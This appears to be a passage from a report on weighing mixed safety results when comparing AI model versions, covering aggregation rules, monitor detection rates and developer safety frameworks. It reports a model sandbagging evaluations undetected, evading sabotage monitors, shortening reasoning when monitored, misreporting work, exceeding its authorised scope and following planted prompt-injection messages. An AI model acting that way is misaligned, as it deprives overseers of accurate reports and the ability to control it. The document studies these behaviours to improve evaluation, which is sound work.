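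Worse detection can also offset a lower failure rate. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, but OpenAI did not publish a detection rate for severe failures in ordinary coding work. If, for illustration, a monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe failures and 75% of Astra's, undetected severe failures would rise from 0.0135% of tasks (10% of 0.135%) to about 0.0158% (25% of 0.063%), even though severe failures overall fell by more than half. The monitor would have to catch about 79% of Astra's severe failures to avoid an increase.

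This calculation treats the flags as a complete count of severe failures, but they also came from a monitor, which can miss some. If it missed 10% of Sol's severe failures and 25% of Astra's, the true rates would be 0.150% and 0.084% of tasks, and the undetected failures would be 0.015% and 0.021% of tasks. The increase in undetected failures would then be larger than calculated above. Astra would still do less harm overall if more than about 8% of the damage from a caught failure could not be undone, which seems likely for an agent that deletes files and moves data.

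### When hard tests and live use disagree

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, did worse than its predecessors on some hard tests but appeared to do better in live use. OpenAI released it in two versions, Instant and Thinking. Before launch, the company had given some ChatGPT users the new models and compared the replies with those of the old ones. OpenAI reported these early live results alongside its usual offline tests:

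| New model | Topic | Hard offline test | Early live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Mental health | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |

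The mental health tests cover conversations in which a user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. The two measures disagreed on mental health for Instant and on emotional reliance for Thinking. OpenAI also measured responses about self-harm and suicide in live use and found no change for Instant and an improvement for Thinking, both with low confidence.

OpenAI didn't treat either measure as the correct one. It described the offline tests, which use bad replies from older models, as closer to a worst case. Live measurements show how often bad replies occur, and they reflect changes in how people behave with the new model. But such replies are rare and the live trials were small, so the live estimates had wide error bars. OpenAI released both models and said it would keep measuring and investigate both topics further. It also mentioned possible remedies, such as sending some conversations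 to a safer model.

Both results for Thinking could be right, because the model may have been less likely to encourage an unhealthy attachment but worse at correcting one that an earlier model had encouraged. In the formula, the hard test estimates the failure rate in one unusual situation, while live measurement combines the failure rates in all situations with how often each occurs.

The regressions for Instant were also small compared with the gains from its predecessor, an October 2025 update that OpenAI had prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that update raised the share of acceptable replies on the hard tests above the August version's, from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Instant lost a little of these gains but still did better than the August version.

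The results for violent wrongdoing conflicted more sharply. Williams and colleagues found that the failure rate on hard prompts rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 4.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. In live use, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 cases per 100,000 replies.

### Whether worst cases or everyday failures should dominate

One reason to give the worst failures the most weight is that severity varies enormously. A model that helps someone release a dangerous virus could do more harm than millions of fabricated facts. That damage would also be permanent, whereas a developer can notice and fix a common, mild failure after release. Because every copy of a model has the same parameters, one weakness can also cause failures in many places at once.

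When people misuse a model deliberately, how often a weakness came up in the past is a poor guide to how often it will come up in future. Ordinary users encounter a weakness by chance, but an attacker looks for it and then uses it repeatedly. A jailbreak that appears in none of a million past conversations may appear in thousands once someone publishes it.

The main objection is that the numbers are often guesses. If a developer can only put the chance of a catastrophe between one in a million and one in a billion, its estimate of expected harm can vary by a factor of 1,000. The number it chooses may then matter more than everything it has measured. A model can also do worse on hard tests but better in ordinary use. A developer that had rejected GPT-5.1 Thinking because of the hard prompts about violence would have kept its users on a model that gave help with violence more often in ordinary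 use.

One argument for giving more weight to prevalence, meaning how often failures occur in real use, is the number of people affected. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, replies that encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. In a billion replies, that would be a rise from 126,000 to 321,000. Even if each reply does little harm, the total harm could be large. Developers can also check a forecast of prevalence against real use after release, which they can rarely do with a forecast of catastrophe.

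But a developer has to decide before release, when it has only the forecast. For emotional reliance, the simulation of GPT-5.4 predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000, a slight improvement, but the actual rate more than doubled. Simulations also miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

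Each argument is most convincing for a different kind of failure. Prevalence is the better guide to accidental failures that people can notice and fix, such as overstated results or bad advice about a spreadsheet. Hard tests deserve more weight when the damage would be permanent or when an attacker would seek out the failure. Emotional reliance is harder to classify, because most cases are probably mild but a few may end in death.

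For rare accidents, Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A developer could replay more of the conversations where a serious failure is likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is of a risky type, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those. The failure occurs only once in ten million conversations overall, but replaying 100,000 risky conversations should produce about ten failures. The developer would then divide the measured rate by 1,000 to estimate the rate in ordinary use. This works only if the developer can identify the risky conversations and people have already had such conversations with an older model.

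## Combining many results into one verdict

A developer that has measured each kind of failure, and has a rough idea of how much each one matters, still needs a rule for turning the results into a verdict. Reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on the same results. Here is an invented mixed record:

| Failure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 4% | 2% |
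| Giving in to jailbreaks | 20% | 10% |
| Misreporting its own work | 2% | 4% |
| Acting outside its authorised scope | 1% | 3% |
| Over-refusal | 8% | 5% |

Five common rules treat this record as follows. The weighted sum gives harmful compliance and jailbreaks a weight of 1 each, over-refusal 0.5, and misreporting and out-of-scope actions w each.

| Rule | Old model → new model | Better model |
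|---|---|---|
| Pareto improvement | Three rates fall, two rise | No verdict |
| Plain average | 7.0% → 4.8% | New |
| Weighted sum | 28 + 3w → 14.5 + 7w | New if w is below about 3.4, otherwise old |
| Worst relative change | Out-of-scope actions triple | Old |
| Minimum standard (at most 2% out-of-scope actions) | 1% passes, 3% fails | Old |

### Whether a gain can pay for a loss

The rules give different verdicts mainly because they differ in whether they allow a better result on one kind of failure to make up for a worse result on another.

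A Pareto improvement makes at least one result better and none worse, so a gain on one test cannot make up for a loss on another. Few people would dispute such a verdict, but it is rare when there are many tests, because at least one result is likely to get worse, if only by chance. The verdict also depends on how finely the developer divides the results. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol at handling harmful requests safely while avoiding unnecessary refusals, but it was not one in biology alone, where Astra refused slightly more harmless requests than Sol did.

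The plain average counts a percentage point the same on every test, so the 10-point fall in jailbreaks outweighs the two rises, which total 4 points. This makes the verdict depend on how hard each test happens to be. Suppose the developer had used a harder test of out-of-scope actions, on which the old model failed 10% of the time and the new one 30%. The new model would still exceed its scope three times as often as the old one, just as it does on the actual test, but the average would have risen from 8.8% to 10.2% and the old model would have won.

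A weighted sum lets the developer set how many jailbreaks count as much as one out-of-scope action. But *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a large enough gain can still offset any loss. Suppose a critical property carries 20% of the weight. A system that scores zero on it and 100% on everything else totals 80% and beats a rival that scores 70% on everything. Giving the critical property more weight makes this less likely but cannot rule it out unless the other properties have zero weight.

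Some weights are hidden inside a single test. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that merging over-refusal and under-refusal into one number assigns a weight to each kind of error and assumes a certain share of harmful requests. In biology, for example, Astra failed 5.5 percentage points less often than Sol on the gravest requests and 1.1 points more often on harmless ones. On a test that simply counted errors, Astra would do better only if more than a sixth of the requests were harmful. Real users surely ask the gravest questions much less often than that, but one dangerous answer could do far more damage than many needless refusals.

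Under the worst-relative-change rule, the developer considers only the failure that grew by the largest factor. Gains elsewhere don't count unless the developer applies the rule in both directions. Switching from the old model to the new one triples out-of-scope actions, while switching back would double harmful compliance and jailbreaks, so the old model still wins. In percentage points, however, the worst loss is 2 points from switching and 10 from switching back, so the new model wins. Relative changes suit rare, grave failures, where a tripling matters even if it is only a fraction of a point. But they can exaggerate trivial changes, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% would count as worse than a rise from 20% to 60%.

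Under a minimum standard, a model that fails one test can't make up for it with gains on others, but the rule ignores differences between passing results. With a 2% ceiling on out-of-scope actions, a model that went from 0.1% to 1.9% would pass, while one that went from 1.9% to 2.1% would fail. The rule also separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones without identifying the best, so it can reject every candidate. If the developer added a 15% ceiling on jailbreaks, the old model would fail as well, and the developer could approve neither. The rule doesn't determine where to set these limits.

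Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models as agents and averaged their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They left safety out and treated any deterioration in it as breaking a hard constraint, because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This score has the same weakness as any average of severity levels, because one highly damaging action counts only as much as four minor violations.

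A developer can combine the rules by using constraints to decide which systems are acceptable and a score only to rank those that pass, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends. This seems the most sensible arrangement for safety results too, provided the developer uses few constraints. As with non-inferiority tests, a good model that must pass dozens of separate standards will probably fail one by chance.

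### Why averages over many tests are fragile

If two tests measure the same thing, an average counts it twice. In the invented record, the totals without the jailbreak test are 15 for the old model and 14 for the new one. If the developer added a second test of out-of-scope actions and got the same results as on the first, the totals would be 16 and 17. The verdict would reverse, although the developer would have learned nothing new about out-of-scope actions.

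Safety tests do overlap in this way. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety tests on up to 192 models and looked for underlying traits that could explain the scores. One trait explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The researchers caution that these names are only summaries and that their data don't clearly show whether there are two traits or three.

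Three of the eight tests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) mainly measured strictness. OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, measured the same trait in reverse. If a developer made a model stricter and its scores rose by 10 points on each of the first three, its average over all eight would rise even with a 25-point loss on OR-Bench-Hard.

Averaging tests whose scores tend to move in opposite directions also gives a poor measure of either. Sha and Zhao (2026) prove in *BenchScope* that if two sets of scores have a correlation of ρ, no positively weighted combination of them can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 for OR-Bench-Hard with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A refusal score combining OR-Bench-Hard with either of the other two would therefore have a correlation of no more than about 0.34 to 0.41 with at least one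 of its parts.

Test labels are a poor guide for a developer who wants to group tests by subject and give each group equal weight. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 tests. Safety tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently, and for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlations between them were frequently near zero or negative. The scoring format mattered more than the subject. For example, tests scored by an AI judge tended to agree with one another whatever they were supposed to measure.

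Some safety tests may also measure general ability. BBQ, a widely reported bias test, includes questions such as which of two people who go to the gym is strong, when the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. An average that includes such tests will tend to favour a more capable new model even if its behaviour is no safer.

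The overlap between tests is hard to measure with few models. When *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared two tests of agent safety on seven models, those that did well on one test seemed to do badly on the other (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A developer that reweighted its tests to correct for a pattern seen in seven models could make its average worse.

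Sha and Zhao measured the effect of overlap between tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models by their average score on six tests of ability. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96). When they left out MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth. They also tried 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of them, and in 12% when the weights were kept close to equal. The choice of tests affected the ranking even more than the weights did. A comparison of two models is less fragile, since a leader among thousands has many close rivals, but the choice of tests and weights can still change which model leads when the two averages are close.

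Adding a test can also change a safety ranking. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. Models in the Llama series looked fairly safe when the researchers asked for harmful content directly. Jailbreak attacks increased their failure rates anywhere from severalfold to orders of magnitude, and substantially changed the ranking of the models.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging, a way to weight tests so that adding copies of a test doesn't change the result. The method sets the weights through a game. In a simple version, one player picks a model to make the score as high as possible, while the other picks a test to make it as low as possible. A copy of a test has no effect because it gives the second player no new options. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects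 that this leaves no way to give important tests more weight, and that the method may end up using only a few tests. In the invented record, the simple version would put all the weight on jailbreaks and none on out-of-scope actions, because both models fail the jailbreak test most often. The new model would win.

### When each test gets a vote

A developer can avoid comparing percentage points by counting the tests on which each model does better. In the example, the new model wins three tests to two. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates.

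With two models, a vote gives a clear answer unless there is a tie. With three or more, it runs into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. No rule that uses only each test's ranking of the models can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible pattern of results.
- If every test ranks model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
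- No single test always decides the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on any third model.

Popular rankings usually violate the last condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models take nine tests and are ranked by how often each beats the others. Two tie for first place. A fourth model is then added, which doesn't change how any test ranks the original three. But the tie breaks, because one leader beats the new model on all nine tests and the other beats it on only six.

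If a developer uses majority votes between pairs of models, a third model cannot disturb the result for the other two, but the results can go round in a circle. This matters for successive versions of a model. In this invented example, each update lowers two of the three failure rates:

| Failure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Misreporting | 4% | 2% | 6% |
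| Out-of-scope actions | 2% | 6% | 4% |

A developer that compared each version only with its predecessor would approve both updates, but version 3 is worse than version 1 on two of the three tests.

Such circles are common in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on accuracy and efficiency in 57 school and university subjects and found circles in 51. In formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. When they ranked models by average position instead, adding one more model changed the order of existing ones in 44 subjects.

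Majority votes among measures always give a consistent ranking under certain conditions. One is that the models can be lined up so that each measure's scores peak at a single point on the line and fall with distance from it. Tests of refusal might meet this condition, with models lined up from the most permissive to the strictest. A record that also covers truthfulness and out-of-scope actions may not, because a model's strictness is a poor guide to either.

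Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, and adding a third model leaves the averages of the other two unchanged. But Zhang and Hardt found that averages are unstable in another way. They simulated scrambling some of the correct answers in a test, which keeps the models in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them, so the test has less influence on the average. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed about which models were best, the more its overall ranking could change (a correlation of 0.96 on one measure of change and 0.77 on another). A single total is therefore least reliable when results are mixed, because mixed results mean that the tests disagree. A developer could get a very stable verdict by copying one test many times, but the verdict would cover only one kind of failure.

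### Results on which other results depend

All of these rules take each score as given. But some properties affect how far a developer can trust the other scores. If a new model is less honest about its work, or its reasoning is harder to monitor, some of its apparent improvements may be failures that nobody noticed. The argument for treating these properties separately goes like this:

1. A failure rate includes only the failures that a grader detects.
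2. In some tests, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning or on its account of its own work.
3. If the model becomes less monitorable or less honest, the grader may miss a larger share of the failures in those tests.
4. A lower measured failure rate may then come from worse detection instead of better behaviour.
5. A total that takes the other scores at face value may count this false improvement in the new model's favour.

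The developer should therefore correct the other scores, or at least widen their margins of error, before combining them. Subtracting a fixed number of points for lower monitorability is not an adequate correction, because the damage depends on how much the developer relies on the other results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and then finds nothing wrong in testing. If the tests would have caught such a fault 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would have caught it only half the time, the same test results leave the chance at about 5%, which is about five times as high.

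*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about audits of AI agents, which it grades from 0 to 3 on three scales. It tests several ways of combining the grades by checking how closely each result tracks the share of faults an audit would be expected to detect. Multiplying the grades matched best (a rank correlation of 0.88), closely followed by taking the lowest grade (0.86). The average did worse (0.78) and tended to overstate the assurance an audit gave. Multiplying makes the total zero if any grade is zero, which is appropriate when the rest of the evidence depends on the property that scored zero.

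Lower monitorability weakens some safety tests more than others. A grader can usually tell from a reply alone whether it contains instructions for making a weapon, so tests of harmful requests are little affected, unless the model recognises the test and behaves better without writing that down. Tests for deception or deliberate underperformance are affected much more. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without being caught, and it could sometimes evade monitors on sabotage tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes another finding from the system card, that merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, was "deeply worried" by the trend.

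In the invented record, misreporting rises from 2% to 4% of tasks. Suppose the test for out-of-scope actions relies on the model's own summary of what it did. If every misreported task hid an out-of-scope action, the true rates would be 3% for the old model and 7% for the new one, instead of 1% and 3%. The new model would still score better on the plain average, but it would score worse on the weighted sum once w exceeded 2.25, instead of 3.4. If the test used a complete log of the model's actions, the developer could leave the figures as they are.

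The main reply is that strong behavioural evidence can make up for weaker monitoring. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released Astra. When it replayed past coding tasks, Astra received fewer than half as many severe flags as Sol. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour, it would have had to catch less than about 42% of Astra's for the true rates to be equal. A drop that large is unlikely for actions that a monitor can recognise without seeing the model's reasoning, such as deleting data. The margin is smaller for mild misbehaviour, such as overstating success, where the flag rate fell by only about 30%. A drop in detection from 90% to 63% would be enough to explain that.

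The reply is therefore convincing where the improvement is large and a grader can check the outcome directly. It is weaker for situations that no test covers. Monitoring after release is one of the main ways to notice new kinds of failure, and good results on the old kinds cannot replace it. The reply also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an advanced model may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so a pass may be evidence of deception. A LessWrong commentary on Astra's system card also disputes OpenAI's view that some of the model's better-aligned behaviour is good news rather than a warning sign.

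Taken too far, this objection would mean that a developer could never show a model was safe by testing it. A pass is evidence of deception only if a deceptive model would pass more often than an honest one. That is possible, since an honest model makes mistakes that a deceptive model trying to look safe might avoid. But if the honest model passed 90% of the time and the deceptive one 99%, a pass would raise a 10% probability of deception only to about 11%. The larger problem is that both models would usually pass, so a developer would learn little from a pass about which one it had.

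A developer can set a minimum standard for monitorability and honesty. If a model falls below it, the developer doesn't accept the other results as grounds for release. If the model meets the standard, the developer can recalculate the scores that depend on these properties, using a pessimistic detection rate, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Publishing the verdict

Every combined score contains value judgements, which readers need to see to decide whether to accept the verdict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to report distinct traits separately, justify any weights, and check whether each new test adds information. The developer should also choose the tests, weights and minimum standards before it sees the results. Otherwise, in the example, someone could choose w = 3 to get the new model released or w = 4 to get it blocked, and either weight would look reasonable.

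Weights fixed beforehand can still be wrong, so the developer should also publish the range of weights over which the verdict holds. For the invented record, it could report that the new model is better unless one misreport or out-of-scope action counts for more than about 3.4 successful jailbreaks. Readers who disagree about the exact weight may then find they agree on the verdict. A company that uses the model as an agent with access to its files may well put the weight above 3.4, while one that runs a public chatbot may put it far below.

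The other weights should be tested in the same way. Raising the weight on over-refusal from 0 to 1 moves the threshold only from 3 to 3.75, so a dispute about that weight would hardly matter. Cutting the weight on jailbreaks from 1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from about 3.4 to 1.4, so the developer should explain that weight more carefully. The threshold also depends on the scores, which are uncertain. If misreporting and out-of-scope actions had each risen by one point instead of two, the threshold would double to 6.75.

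Some researchers already publish such checks. *FinTrace* (2026), which ranks 13 models on financial tasks, recalculated its ranking nine times, leaving out a different measure each time, and the top three models stayed the same. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) ranks models by how their style changes with the prompt. Its top four models were the same under every combined score, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. The paper reported both findings, so readers know to ignore the order of the top three.

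A developer can also let readers set the weights. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that combines a safety score s and a capability score c, both out of 100, as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. The reader chooses w, from 0 (only safety counts) to 1 (only capability counts, and more capable models score lower). Suppose an update raises a model's safety score from 80 to 85 and its capability score from 60 to 70. The new model scores higher than the old one only if w is below about 0.17. The tool can also score each test item by the model's worst response instead of its average one, so readers can see whether the worst responses got worse while the average improved.

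## Judging against the predecessor or against a fixed standard

A new model can be safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough. Suppose a developer decides that a coding agent may delete data without permission in at most 0.1% of tasks. If the old model does this in 1% of tasks and the new one in 0.5%, the new model halves the rate but still fails the standard. If the old model does it in 0.01% of tasks and the new one in 0.05%, the new model deletes data without permission five times as often but meets the standard.

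OpenAI made both kinds of claim about GPT-6 Astra in one announcement, two days before release. It applied a fixed standard when it said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and made a comparison when it said that Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect explicit restrictions. The LessWrong commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts that Astra improved on Sol in practice, but objects that OpenAI called Astra the most aligned model in the world in its announcements, when in the system card it claimed only that Astra scored better than Sol.

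### The case for the predecessor

People have already used the predecessor, so the developer knows something about how it fails outside tests, what attackers have tried and how much harm followed. A fixed ceiling, such as a 0.1% failure rate, is often a guess about how much harm people will tolerate. Relative failure rates are also easier to measure than absolute ones. A developer may not know whether a hard test exaggerates the real failure rate tenfold or a hundredfold, but if it exaggerates both models' rates equally, the ratio between them is still right.

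If the developer withholds the new model, its customers may also keep using the old one. A fixed ceiling of 0.1% would rule out a new model that fails in 0.5% of tasks, even if the old model fails in 1%.

This last argument is weaker if the old model was unsafe. In one test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI, which had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, reports that Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. A successor that followed them in 26% of runs would have halved Sol's rate, but few companies would trust it with private information.

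When both models fall short, the developer can restrict the old one, add safeguards or spend longer repairing the new one. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and later delayed parts of the release while it strengthened protections. The alternatives to releasing Astra at any given moment therefore included releasing a safer version some weeks later, as well as staying with Sol.

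The old model may also stay available after the new one arrives, as the July version of Sol did in OpenAI's coding tool. An attacker can then choose whichever model is easier to exploit. Suppose 10 known jailbreaks work on the old model and 8 work on the new one, with 3 working on both. Replacing the old model reduces the number of working jailbreaks from 10 to 8, but offering both raises it to 15.

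A more capable model can also do more harm at the same failure rate. Suppose attackers can jailbreak either model in 10% of attempts. Once jailbroken, the old model completes the attack 5% of the time and the new one 45% of the time, roughly the shares of software challenges that Sol and Astra broke in OpenAI's capability test. The share of attempts that end in a working attack rises from 0.5% to 4.5%. For the new model to be no more dangerous than its predecessor, jailbreaks could succeed in at most about 1.1% of attempts.

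Other companies' models matter to the comparison too. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. If that is right, withholding a model has a downside that comparing it with its predecessor doesn't measure. But the argument supports giving the model to defenders more than releasing it to everyone, and Pachocki warns against using the argument as an excuse for recklessness.

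### How small losses add up

Suppose a developer lets each new model fail up to one percentage point more often than the last. The first model fails 5% of the time, and each of the next ten releases uses the full allowance. The tenth then fails 15% of the time, although every release met the rule. Other rules would limit the damage differently:

| Each release's yardstick | Largest loss allowed | Highest possible failure rate after ten releases |
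|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 1 percentage point | 15% |
| Previous model | 10% of its failure rate | 13% |
| Previous model | 20% of its failure rate | 31% |
| Original model | 1 percentage point | 6% |
| Best model so far | 1 percentage point | 6%, or less if an earlier release improved |

These are worst cases. If one-point gains and losses were equally likely, the rate would typically end within about 3 points of where it started. Losses will outnumber gains if the developer keeps trading a little safety for speed or usefulness, which the rule allows every time.

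A non-inferiority test slows this drift but doesn't stop it. It would rarely pass a model that had truly lost the full point, because the whole confidence interval has to lie below the margin. With enough prompts, though, it would nearly always pass a model that had lost half a point. Ten such losses would double the failure rate to 10%.

Medical researchers call the same problem biocreep. Suppose a placebo cures 50% of patients and the standard drug cures 70%, and regulators accept a new drug if its cure rate is no more than 5 percentage points below that of the drug it is compared with. If each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, the fourth could be no better than the placebo. The usual remedy is to compare new drugs with the best-established treatment, which has beaten a placebo, rather than with the most recently approved one.

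It isn't clear how often biocreep happens. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of drug trials and found it rare, except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next. AI developers face a similar problem if they rely on an old model's published score, which can go out of date when the test changes, as Sol's did on the planted-target test. Unlike drug researchers, they can cheaply rerun the old model on the current test.

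An AI developer can therefore keep one old model as a fixed reference and test it alongside every new one. If the developer allowed a failure rate at most one percentage point above the original model's, it would reject the second release in the example, which fails 7% of the time. The reference becomes less useful as newer models improve. It may lack the abilities that a new test covers, or fail so often on a hard test that any successor looks good. Comparing with the best model so far helps, but its score is probably partly luck, so the developer should rerun that model on new prompts. If the reference was itself unsafe, the developer also needs a fixed maximum failure rate.

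### What the developers' frameworks require

The leading developers have published fixed standards, but mainly for the most serious risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-evaluation group METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. Developers would stop if a dangerous capability emerged before they could put the right protections in place.

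OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not block a release over ordinary regressions, such as a new model being worse at avoiding gore or more likely to overwrite a user's files.

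When a model reaches the High or Critical threshold, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list the ways such harm could happen, then choose safeguards against each one and decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. The group weighs this evidence against the model's capability and the threat. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, so even this standard is partly relative.

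OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't give a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may apply precise limits internally, but outsiders can't check a release against unpublished limits.

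Some of the framework's thresholds do use a fixed reference. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, the baseline is what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and three successive models raise it to 15%, 20% and 25%. Each increase is only 5 percentage points, but the third model gives the novice two and a half times the original chance. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale uses today's tools as its baseline. That works for measuring what one new jailbreak adds, but it would not capture this slow rise.

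Developers can also change their own standards. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it on August 18, 2026, with models approaching the thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, citing essentially the 2025 definition.

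OpenAI's practice did become stricter during those weeks. The company required its highest level of security for all work involving Astra or hacking models, and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met the new requirements. These requirements worked as a fixed standard, because a job that didn't meet them stayed paused however well Astra compared with Sol.

The framework also has a clause on what competitors release. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. OpenAI then sets three further conditions:

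- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The reasoning resembles the case for judging against the predecessor, except that the alternative attackers could use anyway is a competitor's model. It shares the weakness that the alternative may be unsafe. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but if an even less careful company releases a comparable model, the clause could allow OpenAI to lower them again. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether an increase in that risk is meaningful.

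Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise concerns catastrophic risks and doesn't cover ordinary regressions. Version 2.2, from May 2025, guarded against drift by requiring Anthropic to check whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had comprehensively assessed, which was not necessarily the previous release. Several small capability gains could therefore add up and trigger a new assessment. That version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

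Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026 and made Anthropic's commitments depend more on the rest of the industry. Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a model on its own whenever the company lacked adequate protections. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do, and publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how that model changes the assessment.

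Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised in September 2025, sets critical capability levels for severe risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Before externally launching a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The framework is not meant for assessing the small safety regressions in Gemini model cards.

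OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a lower bar for severity and was written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protections. OpenAI also has to document why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail. Most regressions in a system card would still fall far below this bar.

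### The EU's reference-model rule

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains an explicit rule for comparing a new model with an older one. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI is a full signatory, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model enters the market. The Model Report covers evaluations, safeguards and external evaluators' findings, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

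The Code lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model may qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. An older model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

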